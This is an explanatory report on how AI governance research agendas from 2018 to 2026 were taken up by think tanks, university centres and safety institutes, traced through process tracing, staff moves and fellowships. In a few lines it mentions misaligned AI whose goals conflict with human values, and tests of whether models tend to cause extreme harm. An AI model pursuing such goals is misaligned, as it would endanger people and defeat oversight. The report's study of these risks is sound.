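# How AI governance research agendas were taken up by policy research organizations and safety institutes, 2019 to 2026

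## What counts as taking up an agenda

AI governance means the norms and institutions that shape how people build and deploy artificial intelligence, together with the research and policy work that tries to make the outcome good. This wording follows *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2022), the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford (GovAI) while the field was forming. His slides for a talk, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019), separate a descriptive sense of the term, the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, from a normative sense, a good set of such processes. In *AI Governance* (2018), Dafoe distinguished governance from the related technical field of AI safety. Safety researchers work on how to build AI systems, while governance researchers work on the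 institutions and settings in which people build and use them.

That 2018 text is an agenda document, meaning a published text that lists research questions for a field and invites others to work on them. More such texts followed, and *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that research agendas and syllabi increasingly structure the field. Over the same years, think tanks, security research centers, universities and governments in the UK, the US and China hired people to work on the risks of advanced AI. Some of their work closely resembles items on the agendas.

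Resemblance to an agenda item is weak evidence of uptake, however. Dafoe wrote his agenda to introduce researchers to a whole space of problems, and he deliberately gave no strong advice on which to tackle first. It covers topics as varied as the measurement of AI progress, surveillance, public opinion and races between great powers, so almost any later programme on AI will match some part of it. Being listed also doesn't mean an item will be acted on, since most policy ideas are never adopted. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, starts from the observation that there are more complex problems than governments have the attention and resources to address. Each case therefore requires establishing two things: how far an organization went with an agenda item, and whether the agenda contributed to that work.

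### Who pays, who sets the questions, who reads

Think tanks produce policy studies, usually from outside government, and often argue for their conclusions. Donations fund much of the work, and many think tanks also take government grants. Senior staff choose which questions to study, within the limits of what donors will support. Think tanks write for officials, legislators and their aides, journalists and companies.

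Security research centers work mainly on defence, intelligence and related matters. One American model is the federally funded research and development center, which a university or company runs for a government department. It meets long-term research needs that the department's own staff or ordinary contractors could not meet as well. The department funds the work, has the most influence over the research questions, and sees the results first. Some of those results stay secret, so a thin public record is weaker evidence of inactivity here than at a think tank. The categories also overlap. RAND, a nonprofit that grew out of a 1940s project between Douglas Aircraft and the Air Force, runs such federal centers and also accepts philanthropic money.

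In a university center, academics set the questions and other academics are the first readers, even if the center hopes to reach ministers. Foundations and the university provide the money. In *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe thanked the Open Philanthropy Project, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute as funders, and Oxford and its Future of Humanity Institute as hosts. Researchers at such a center can pursue questions that no official has raised, but officials are not obliged to read the results.

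A safety institute is a government-backed body that studies or tests advanced AI for serious risks. It is publicly funded, and ministers set its limits. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the early institutes in Japan, the UK and the US all had technical staff inside government, a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI, and a focus on evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. They write mainly for government. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says its purpose is to inform governments so that they can keep the public safe.

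### Four grades of uptake

Uptake means that an organization starts work on an agenda item. The four grades of uptake used here were created for this report and are not a standard measure from political science.

| Grade | What the organization has done | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | Named the item without assigning anyone to it | A passage in a strategy, speech or publication |
| Project | Carried out or commissioned one bounded piece of work | A report, a workshop record or a contract |
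| Programme | Set up a named stream of work with its own staff and more than one output | A staff list or job notices under that name, and at least two outputs |
| Mandate | Accepted an official remit or legal duty, with a budget, to work on the matter | A statute, ministerial statement or founding document, and a sign of public money |

Each grade applies to one item at one organization on one date. An item has an institutional home once at least one organization's work on it is graded programme or mandate. Where the evidence leaves doubt, the lower grade applies. For example, if a web page announces a "programme" but lists only one paper, the work is a project until a second output appears. The scale does not measure quality, so a single excellent report is still a project, and a neglected legal duty is still a mandate as long as its budget lasts. Only a public authority can confer a mandate,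 so a university center funded by foundation grants will normally stop at programme, however large it grows.

An institute's mandate may cover only part of what outsiders regard as one subject. In a statement on the UK Parliament record, a minister said that AISI's work includes chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The minister also said that it does not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination, which the department handled elsewhere. AISI therefore has a mandate to take up an agenda item on AI-assisted bioweapons but not one on discriminatory algorithms, although both are risks of AI.

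### How problems, proposals and politics meet

The best-known account of how an idea reaches a government's agenda comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book dealt with federal policymaking in Washington. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) lays out its parts. Kingdon described problems, proposals and politics as three "streams" that run largely apart from one another. He rejected the idea that a politician notices a problem, officials draw up the options and the politician then picks the best one. Attention to problems shifts suddenly, often after a striking event. Proposals develop slowly, as researchers, officials and interest groups circulate ideas and pare them down until they look feasible, affordable and acceptable. Whether anyone in power wants to act depends on elections, party pressure and public mood. Major change needs all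 three streams to come together during a short opening that Kingdon called a window, and most windows close before anyone has used them.

Advocates often have to prepare a proposal first and then wait for a problem to attach it to. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, define them by the time, energy and resources they invest in changing an agenda. A research agenda gives them less to work with than a draft law would, because most of its entries are questions, and somebody has to turn a question into a proposal before a minister can adopt it.

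On this view, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and an agenda from 2018 can both help explain the same programme, since the release may account for its date and the agenda for its content. Kingdon also thought that even a major event may not hold attention unless it strengthens a worry people already had, so earlier writing could have contributed by raising that worry.

Agenda documents are only one form of that earlier writing. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, studied opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s to the period after ChatGPT. Their preliminary finding was that academics steered the AI debate more than politicians did. The evidence is limited to newspapers in one country and does not cover budgets, but it suggests one way expert opinion could reach a government without officials reading a research agenda.

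Kingdon wrote about government, so his model needs some adjusting to fit the organizations in this report. A think tank or university center can start a programme without a minister's consent, so a director's interest and a funder's decision take the place of politics there. DeLeo and colleagues also relay the complaint that scholars who apply the model share its vocabulary but not its definitions. The model is useful for deciding where to look for influence, but poorly suited to showing that a particular text influenced a particular organization.

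### Telling influence from resemblance

Political scientists do that second job with a method called process tracing. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in the light of research questions and hypotheses. The investigator takes a single case, asks what traces each competing explanation would have left if it were true, and looks for them. Collier suggests beginning with a timeline.

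The first check on any claim that an agenda caused a programme is whether the agenda came before the decision to create the programme. The date on the cover can mislead, because people may have read an earlier draft. Dafoe dates the first draft of his agenda to July 2017 and version 1.0 to August 2018, so anyone who saw the draft could have used it more than a year before version 1.0.

The next kinds of evidence, citation and shared wording, deserve less trust than they usually get. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or the standard chapters on his model. Two coders found that only 334 of these, about one in ten, said in their abstracts that they set out to apply, test or examine the model. That count may miss articles that used the model without saying so in the abstract. Even so, a footnote citing an agenda in a think tank's report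 shows little more than that somebody knew of it. A shared distinctive phrase, or a shared and unusual way of dividing up a problem, is better evidence.

A link through a person or a grant shows how an idea could have spread. Someone who worked on the agenda may have later run the programme, or one funder may have paid for both. Such links are easy to find in a small field. Dafoe thanks about forty people by name and describes his text as drawing on the thinking of a whole community. One of those people may have held an idea before the agenda recorded it, then carried it to a new employer. The agenda and the programme would then have a common source, and neither would have caused the other. Recollections don't settle the matter either, because authors and funders benefit from being seen as influential, and the heads of new programmes benefit from being seen as original.

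Finally, something other than a research agenda may explain an organization's work. ChatGPT is the obvious alternative explanation for anything that began in 2023. A minister's own interest is harder to separate from an agenda's influence. A minister who is already worried about AI can found an institute that no researcher asked for, but may have got the worry from an adviser who had read an agenda.

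Collier distinguishes four tests for an explanation, according to whether it must pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it. To illustrate them, suppose a researcher publishes an agenda in 2020. One of its questions is how an outside inspector could check how much computing power a company used to train a model, a task the agenda divides into counting chips, reading their logs and interviewing staff. In June 2023 a fictional think tank, the Northgate Institute, opens a four-person programme on the same problem. The hypothesis is that the agenda led to the programme, and the rival hypothesis is that Northgate was reacting to ChatGPT and to a minister who had begun to ask about AI.

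Passing a straw-in-the-wind test is neither necessary nor sufficient to confirm a hypothesis. Northgate's subject matches the agenda item, and its website includes the agenda in a reading list. Both facts make the hypothesis slightly more plausible, but neither would be surprising if it were false.

A hoop test is one that a hypothesis must pass, though passing does not confirm it. The hypothesis passes here because Northgate's board first discussed the programme in February 2023, three years after the agenda came out. Board papers from 2019 containing the same plan would have ruled out the hypothesis.

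Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a hypothesis, but failing one does not rule it out. The founding proposal at Northgate divides the problem into the same three tasks as the agenda, in the same order, and its author had been a research assistant on the agenda. The strength of this evidence depends on how unusual the division is. Collier makes the same point about a surgical knife in the Holmes story, which is a smoking gun if such knives are extraordinary and a straw in the wind if they are merely uncommon. The match would mean little if arms-control manuals had used the three-part scheme for decades. If a search finds the scheme nowhere before 2020, however, the match is strong evidence that the agenda shaped what the programme studies.

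A doubly decisive test would both confirm the hypothesis and eliminate its rivals. A board minute from mid-2022, before ChatGPT, that approved the programme and gave the agenda as the reason would come close. The actual minute, from February 2023, records that a donor had offered money for work on AI the month before. Collier warns that single tests this strong are rare in social science, as does BetterEvaluation, a website for people who assess public programmes. Several weaker tests together can sometimes serve the same purpose, but only if they eliminate every rival, and at Northgate they have not eliminated the ChatGPT explanation.

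The rival explanation can be true without the hypothesis being false. In a 2019 addendum, Collier discusses work by Sherry Zaks showing that rival explanations need not exclude each other. Northgate plausibly got its funding because of ChatGPT and its question from the agenda. Without the agenda, Northgate would probably still have had an AI programme in 2023, but probably a different one. The agenda probably influenced the programme's content, but the evidence does not prove that it caused the programme.

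## What the agenda documents asked for

The agenda documents published between 2018 and 2026 differ widely in how much they specify. The earliest is a 53-page survey of questions with no instructions about who should answer them. The most recent lists, under each question, the kinds of organization that should work on it.

### Dafoe's agenda of 2018

Dafoe wrote for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize extreme stakes, such as those in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. He therefore concentrated on extreme risks, but cautioned that this did not imply they were likely. He added that risks often need attention sooner than opportunities do, and that markets are less likely to deal with them.

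He listed four sources of catastrophe:

- **Robust totalitarianism.** Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and pervasive sensors could shift power from the public to elites, and especially to leaders.
- **Great-power war.** A state might attack to forestall a rival's advantage, or a crisis might escalate faster than people could manage.
- **Misaligned systems.** AI that outperforms people across the board could have goals that conflict with human values. Dafoe thought a race would make this much likelier, because safety work takes time and money.
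- **Value erosion from competition.** Each actor might keep giving up what it ultimately cares about in order to stay powerful enough to compete.

Only misalignment is a fault in the AI system itself. The other three could happen without one, so an agency that tests models would address only part of the list.

Dafoe divided the research into three clusters and compared them to the problems of building a new city. The technical landscape is like the price and strength of steel. AI politics is like the rival aims of developers, residents and businesses, and the ways they might learn to cooperate. Ideal governance is like the master plan they could agree on. His labels varied. *Governing the AI Revolution*, an undated talk abstract from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford, calls the third cluster "AI governance". The three-way division is therefore a better marker of the agenda than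 any of its headings.

The technical landscape contains most of the questions an employer could assign to a new recruit. Dafoe wanted researchers to measure each important company's and country's inputs to AI progress, which he took to be computing power, talent, data, insight and money. He also wanted models that predict performance from those inputs, and explicit forecasts that later evidence could prove wrong.

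An appendix to Dafoe's agenda sets six conditions for a good forecasting target, in enough detail for a forecasting team to start work from it. One condition is accuracy. Let E mean that an important event, such as AI becoming able to replace a large group of workers, has happened or is close, and let Y mean that an AI system has reached the target. Dafoe wanted P(Y | E) and P(not Y | not E) both to be near 1. A test that developers can game fails the second of these requirements, because a system can pass it while the event is still far off. Dafoe also wanted targets with a probability near 50 per cent over the forecast period, since people learn little when something they all thought very unlikely fails to happen.

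The same cluster covers AI safety, but only as far as governance depends on it. Dafoe asked how much safety a developer gets for a given amount of money, computing power, talent or testing time. On the easy view he described, preventing catastrophe costs 1 to 10 per cent of what the system costs to develop. On a middle view it costs 10 to 100 per cent, and on the hardest view more than 100 per cent. If safety costs little and a small lead over competitors brings little reward, the problem is probably manageable without radical new institutions. Governments may need more extreme measures if safety is expensive and a small lead brings a large reward.

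AI politics covers domestic politics, the world economy and international security. On domestic politics, Dafoe was interested in what keeps governments accountable. Dictators, for example, have historically needed officers and soldiers willing to carry out repression, and autonomous weapons could remove that check. On the economy, he asked whether a few firms would capture most of the value from AI, and whether countries would compete to cut taxes on them. On security, he worried about races in which being ahead brings such large gains that competitors sacrifice caution to get there. He wanted researchers to test, for example, whether a race becomes more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks.

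Dafoe also described four international bodies that might prevent or end a race, in order of increasing power. The weakest would set safety standards. A stronger one would also verify compliance and authorise states to impose sanctions, as the World Trade Organization does. The next would enforce the rules itself, and the strongest would hold a monopoly on the dangerous technology. He thought AI was in several respects a poor candidate for agreement, because states did not agree on what would count as compliance, could not easily verify it, and might suffer badly if they kept their word while another state cheated. He suggested that technical inventions could help with verification and reduce the danger from cheating.

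Ideal governance starts from what states and companies would build if they could cooperate fully. Dafoe asked which values different groups share, which institutions could serve them, and how to describe the benefits of cooperation simply enough to motivate it. He saw a tension between security and autonomy. Preventing new extreme risks might require central control of AI development, or close surveillance of AI projects with the power to shut them down, but the institution with that power would have to resist capture by a tyrant. His practical reason for starting early was that people may agree more readily to share future wealth while they don't yet know who will own it. He called this the least developed cluster, both in his own text and among people in the field, and his discussion of positive visions is less than a page long.

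### A survey without priorities

Dafoe did not rank all this because, he said, the community had a vast range of work to do and people should specialise, though he could recommend priorities to any given individual. He gave newcomers similar advice in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview with the career advice charity 80,000 Hours. He said they should get a feel for the field and ask what they are good at, instead of hunting for the most neglected problem with the highest leverage.

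He did supply criteria for choosing questions, which should be important, tractable, neglected and suited to the researcher's skills and interests. He considered a question more likely to be tractable if a researcher can tackle it in isolation or reduce it to facts that someone can settle. It is more likely to be neglected if it does not directly and exclusively serve anyone's profit or power and falls outside the usual research communities. These criteria can conflict. Measuring computing power is tractable, but companies and governments have their own reasons to do it. The design of a global institution has few natural sponsors and is hard to reduce to facts.

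Dafoe also hinted at some priorities. He described international security as potentially the most important part of AI politics, and thought the questions about domestic politics were generally less relevant if very general AI arrived within ten years. He judged an international agency for safety standards "almost certainly worth pursuing". But these passing remarks do little to explain why an organization chose one item and left another, which has to be explained by money, staff and events.

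The agenda also has little on how research would reach government. In the 2018 text, Dafoe mentioned policy as a subject for later study but gave it no section. In slides posted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), he used policy as a fourth heading, for turning long-term goals into concrete near-term actions.

### Narrower questions and named actors

Later authors addressed some of the same questions, and most were more specific about who should act. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) started from the difficulty outsiders have in checking AI developers' claims about their systems. Nearly sixty authors from companies, universities and think tanks described ten mechanisms for making such claims checkable, with recommendations for developers, funders and governments. Two recommendations were specific enough to assign to someone almost as written. One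 called for a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits, and the other called for at least one AI laboratory to give a detailed account of the computing power used in a single project.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) was written for policymakers and the companies that build the most capable models. Toby Shevlane worked at Google DeepMind, and his co-authors included Dafoe and people from competing companies, universities and nonprofits. They asked for tests of whether a model could cause extreme harm, for instance through cyber-attacks, and whether it would tend to do so. They wanted the results to guide decisions about training, release and security.

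*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) addresses governments. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The paper proposes a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements so that officials can see what companies are building, and enforcement powers that might include licences. Each of these would need an office with staff. Both 2023 papers came out within eight months of ChatGPT's release, so a government programme from later that year could have drawn on them even if no one working on it had read the 2018 agenda.

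*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* is a resource for technical researchers and funders who want to contribute to governance. Technical AI governance means technical analysis and tools that help people make, apply or check rules for AI. Researchers in this field can identify where intervention is necessary, test whether a proposed measure would be effective, and build mechanisms for enforcing it.

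The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting of more than a hundred participants from several countries, including the United States and China. It covers technical research on assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. It is intended for researchers and funders, who could hire people to work in any of these three areas. It also identifies safety research that rivals have reason to share.

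*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) went furthest in assigning the work. Eight of its 29 authors belonged to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, and others to MIT, Stanford and the Beijing-based Concordia AI. Dafoe had thanked two of them, Robert Trager and Brian Tse, in 2018. The paper examined what AI makes difficult at each stage of ordinary risk management, from planning to mitigation. It sorted the problems by cause: scientists disagree, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or organizations fail to apply what experts already accept.

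One problem Ziosi and colleagues raise is how much risk is acceptable. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of performance at which they add safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such a threshold mainly shows that harm is possible, not how likely or severe it would be. They ask how to tie criteria for acceptable risk to harm, and assign the question to developers' safety and policy teams, standards bodies, several kinds of researcher, and affected members of the public.

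Another problem is that some companies measure only the risk that a new model adds to a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline keeps rising, total risk can grow even though each release looks harmless. No company can solve this alone, and the agenda assigns the problem to intergovernmental bodies as well as developers and outside evaluators.

The paper lists 26 problems in planning, identifying and analysing risk. It assigns 24 of these to AI developers and eight to regulators, with some assigned to both. It does not name a safety institute for any of them, although the category "third-party evaluators" could include one. The paper deliberately proposes no solutions, on the grounds that people closer to each problem may be better placed to find them. A web page for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Frontier AI Governance* workstream describes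 the work as a "living" resource that should serve as a map for research, policy and practice.

### How one question changed

Much of the series addresses how outsiders can check an AI system. In 2018 Dafoe asked how far the characteristics of safe AI would be observable from outside, because oversight and agreements between rivals would depend on it. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues wanted a task force on audits. In 2026 Ziosi and colleagues drew on research suggesting that testing only a model's outputs misses some risks, and asked how assessors could get deeper access without exposing trade secrets or making misuse easier. They also noted that in many early audits the developer had chosen and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and sometimes been able to block publication of bad results. They therefore listed independence as a separate problem and assigned it to evaluators, public authorities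 and researchers.

Each version of the question was easier to turn into a project than the last, and its purpose also shifted. Dafoe meant both oversight in general and verification between competitors in a race, possibly between states. The later versions mostly concern an auditor examining a company. A programme on company audits therefore matches the 2020 item more closely than the 2018 question about agreements.

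Much of what Dafoe covered does not appear in the later lists. Ziosi and colleagues dealt with the processes that organizations use to manage safety risks, and their paper has no section on arms races, the sharing of wealth or world order. They warned that a short list of open problems in an area may mean that nobody yet understands the area well enough to state its problems clearly. The same caution applies to whole subjects that drop out between one document and the next, since their absence does not show that they have been settled.

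### Twelve items to follow

The table gives the first clear statement of each item in these documents. Text in quotation marks is original, and the rest is paraphrased. Some items appeared earlier in a more general form. For example, Dafoe asked in 2018 about closing off AI research and assets in general, but did not mention model weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

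| Item | First clear statement | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring capabilities | Dafoe, 2018 | "What are the most important AI capabilities that we should be tracking?" |
| Forecasting progress | Dafoe, 2018 | "to what extent can we forecast the development of AI" |
| Verification of agreements | Dafoe, 2018 | On a common safety policy: "Will we be able to verify compliance with that policy?" |
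| Race dynamics | Dafoe, 2018 | "what is the expected risk incurred by race dynamics?" |
| Concentration of power | Dafoe, 2018 | "Power and control could radically shift away from publics, towards elites" |
| Redistribution of gains | Dafoe, 2018 | "collective commitments for redistributing wealth in the future" |
| Positive visions | Dafoe, 2018 | "a simple, compelling, broadly appealing vision of the benefits from cooperation" |
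| Independent audits | Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | A task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | Tests of whether a model could cause extreme harm, and whether it would tend to |
| Securing model weights | Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | Strong information security for models that might pose extreme risks |
| Registration and licensing | Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Reporting duties for frontier developers, and powers to enforce safety standards |
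| Criteria for acceptable risk | Ziosi and colleagues, 2026 | Criteria that are "meaningfully tied to harms" |

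## How people carried agendas into institutions

When an organization hires someone who worked on a research agenda or commented on it, it takes on that person's view of which questions matter, along with the names of other people to hire and methods the recruit has already tried. Baobao Zhang, whom Dafoe thanks in his 2018 research agenda, worked with him on a survey of 2,000 Americans' attitudes to AI. By 2020 she was at Cornell, studying Americans' views on privacy and surveillance during the pandemic.

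The employer decides how much of a new recruit's research agenda it can use. A security think tank has little reason to pay for work on sharing the world's future wealth, however much the recruit cares about it. Only the organization's output can therefore show whether work on a question continued after the recruit moved there.

### The people Dafoe thanked

In the first footnote of his agenda, Dafoe thanks 39 people for comments, conversations and related work. GovAI's annual report for 2020 lists employers for about a dozen of them. Sources for later years include official pages, such as the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) and the website of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, and press reporting, chiefly Bordelon's Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023).

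The table covers 16 of the 39. CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University that opened in 2019.

| Person | Posts | Kind of employer (latest post) | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | GovAI affiliate, 2020; AISI from October 2023, Chief Technology Officer by 2024 | Safety institute | AI Security Institute |
| Geoffrey Irving | AISI, Research Director, 2024 | Safety institute | AI Security Institute |
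| Ben Garfinkel | GovAI, then part of Oxford, 2020 | University | GovAI |
| Robert Trager | UCLA and visitor at GovAI, 2020; later co-lead of the AI Governance Initiative, Oxford | University | AI Governance Initiative |
| Baobao Zhang | Cornell, 2020 | University | GovAI |
| Carrick Flynn | CSET, 2020 | Policy organization | GovAI |
| Roxanne Heston | CSET, 2020 | Policy organization | GovAI |
| Helen Toner | CSET, 2020 | Policy organization | GovAI |
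| Remco Zwetsloot | CSET, 2020; executive director of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, 2023 | Policy organization | Bordelon |
| Brian Tse | Co-author of a GovAI syllabus on China, 2020; Concordia AI, Beijing | Policy organization | GovAI |
| Cullen O'Keefe | OpenAI, 2020; later the Institute for Law & AI | Policy organization | GovAI |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic, chief executive, 2023 | AI company | Bordelon |
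| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, 2020 | AI company | GovAI |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, 2020 | AI company | GovAI |
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy, director of AI strategy, 2023 | Grantmaker | Bordelon |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Open Philanthropy, senior program officer for AI governance, 2023 | Grantmaker | Bordelon |

Of the sixteen people, six had their latest listed post in policy organizations outside government, three in universities, three in AI companies, two at a grantmaker and two at a government institute. In 2020, four of the sixteen were at CSET and four were at OpenAI, including Amodei, who left that December and later co-founded Anthropic.

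Dafoe wrote most of the text himself, however, and some people may be thanked in the footnote for a single conversation. Few of the credits are as specific as the one to Daniel Dewey, who suggested the wording for the risk of value erosion through competition. In some cases, institutions influenced Dafoe. His account of how much AI might change the world, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, quotes a post that Karnofsky wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2016. If Open Philanthropy later acted on that idea, it was acting on an idea it had already published itself.

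The table also favours people who stayed in the field, because it relies on pages by AI governance organizations and on a journalist who was investigating them. Someone who left in 2019 for unrelated work would appear in neither source. Several entries are from 2020 and will be out of date. The other 23 people may have gone in different directions, so the proportions are weak evidence about the whole list.

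### What survived a change of employer

Carrick Flynn's publications from 2020 show how an employer can narrow an agenda. He wrote with GovAI colleagues about a "windfall clause", a promise by AI developers to give away much of their profit if they captured an extremely large part of the world economy. He also co-wrote a chapter on superintelligent AI with Dafoe and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. His work with CSET colleagues was about whether more data gives a country an advantage in military AI.

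The comparison is imperfect because Dafoe had already cited a version of the chapter in 2018, before CSET existed, so Flynn's interests may have changed along with his job. But his colleagues' work had the same slant. Zwetsloot co-wrote a CSET brief on the workforce for advanced computer chips, and Heston and Toner proposed a federal initiative on data and privacy. Chips, talent and data were three of the inputs to AI progress that Dafoe had wanted researchers to measure. All three can be studied with public statistics and are of immediate interest to defense officials. Redistribution and positive visions of the future fit a security center's remit much less well.

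The agenda did not necessarily create CSET. The center's founding director, Jason Matheny, is not among the people Dafoe thanks, and Open Philanthropy, which provided almost all of CSET's money, had its own views on AI by 2016. Dafoe, Open Philanthropy and several of CSET's early staff belonged to the same circle before the center opened, and that circle could have produced both the agenda and CSET's interest in the same inputs.

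AISI's first chair arrived in June 2023, when the responsible department employed a single AI researcher. Leung joined in October, so her arrival cannot explain why the government started the work, but it was early enough for her to influence its content. A year after the Bletchley summit, Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*, listed tests for cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society. The list included nothing on who gets the profits from AI, the subject of the windfall clause, which Leung had co-written. Among her publications from 2020, the closest to AISI's remit is a paper on tracing engineered pathogens to their makers.

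Universities probably filter researchers' agendas less than government bodies do. Trager came to AI from international relations, and in 2020 he published with Dafoe on whether women's suffrage makes democracies less likely to fight each other. He now co-leads a research group at Oxford with Michael Osborne, a machine learning specialist, and can work on agreements between states without needing a request from a minister.

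### Losses to AI companies

Some of the people best placed to pursue the agenda in public institutions went to the companies it was meant to govern. In 2020 Toby Shevlane was at GovAI, where he and Dafoe, its director, asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. By 2023 both men were at Google DeepMind, and Shevlane led the paper that called for tests of extreme risks. The move gave him models to test and colleagues who could build the tests. Each departure was a sizable loss for GovAI, which had a core team of nine in 2020.

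People often kept ties to a center after leaving it, which can give the center continued access to their expertise. In 2020, GovAI counted 21 affiliates and collaborators, more than twice the size of its core team, including Brundage and O'Keefe, who both worked at OpenAI. OpenAI researchers led the 2020 report on trustworthy AI development, and nine of its 59 authors were GovAI researchers or affiliates.

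When a specialist joins an AI developer, one fewer person can check developers' claims without a stake in the result. This loss matters most for agenda items such as independent audits, and less for something like forecasting, where a company researcher can publish a prediction that anyone can later compare with events.

When staff leave a government institute, it also has to rebuild some of their work. Ilott and Leung estimate that AISI's tests took thousands of hours of work. Some of the knowledge from that work leaves with the people who did it, and governments are slow to hire replacements and pay technical staff much less than companies do. AISI has reduced the loss by releasing Inspect, its software for running tests, which other governments and some developers now use too. Because the method is already public, staff who leave for one of those developers take less knowledge away from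 AISI.

### Routes for newcomers

The moves described so far mostly involved people who already knew one another. Fellowships open the same route to people without those connections. GovAI had a fellowship by 2020, and by 2026 it offered a three-month fellowship in the UK, another in Washington, and year-long posts for research scholars. The three-month fellowships take early-career people and professionals from other fields. Fellows work on a supervised AI governance research project, according to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up*. For the Washington fellowship, GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* also lists workshops, sessions with policy experts and advice on what job to take next.

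GovAI is vague about how many fellows go to each institution. The notice for its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* lists alumni in the American, British and EU governments, at CSET and RAND, at Oxford and Cambridge, and at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, but gives no numbers. A GovAI advertisement for an American programme names the National Security Council, AISI and the EU AI Office, but its list covers alumni, affiliates and staff with "experience" in such places, and some may have had that experience before they came to GovAI.

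Some people also attend more than one of the programmes that train people for this field. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 fellowship alumni, found 13 links between GovAI and the ERA fellowship, nine between GovAI and IAPS, and seven between GovAI and Talos. A link seems to mean a person who did both programmes. Adding up each programme's alumni would therefore overstate how many people have entered the field.

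The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people in government directly. It grew out of a fellowship run for Open Philanthropy, which published the names, backgrounds and hosts of the first class of 15 fellows in 2022. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. One was a former GovAI research fellow, and another had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, GovAI's host. Most had no such connection. They came from places such as the chip company NVIDIA, the American Psychological Association and a start-up accelerator, and few of them probably learned their field from Dafoe's agenda.

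The Horizon Institute for Public Service reports more than 80 placements since 2022 and another 35 fellows in 2026, its largest cohort. Applicants need no policy experience. Fellows receive ten weeks of part-time training, according to Rutgers University, and Horizon then helps them find a host for one or two years. TechCongress, a comparable programme that works only with Congress, announced 15 fellows for 2026 in *Where They're Serving*.

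Horizon's figures for what its fellows do after the program depend on what it counts. In 2025 the Horizon Institute for Public Service said that all its alumni had gone on to full-time policy or public service work or to a graduate program. A year later, Binghamton University's notice *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026) put the share in full-time policy and government roles at over 90 per cent. Neither figure measures the fellowship's effect, since applicants often already wanted to work in government. Founders Pledge recommended the organization in an assessment for donors, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, but judged it too early to be confident about the effect on careers.

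RAND hosts Horizon fellows, and its graduate school for policy analysts, the Pardee RAND Graduate School, is one of the places Horizon's alumni went next.

### The dispute over Horizon's fellows

In October 2023, Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators working most closely with the majority leader on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for companies that develop advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of fellows who work in government offices.

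Critics told Bordelon that the arrangement was drawing attention towards human extinction and away from harms that AI already causes. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy were likely to get less attention. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that lawmakers would not recognise the funder's interest behind the advice. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, whatever the fellows' own opinions.

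Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, was an early investor in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz said he would give any returns from the investment to philanthropy. Raji argued that only a few companies could satisfy a licensing regime, so licences would entrench them. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for the most capable models would burden those companies and leave smaller ones alone. They were partly talking about different competitors. Levine's version of the rules would help a start-up that builds modest systems but create a new barrier for one that hoped to catch up with OpenAI. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed it.

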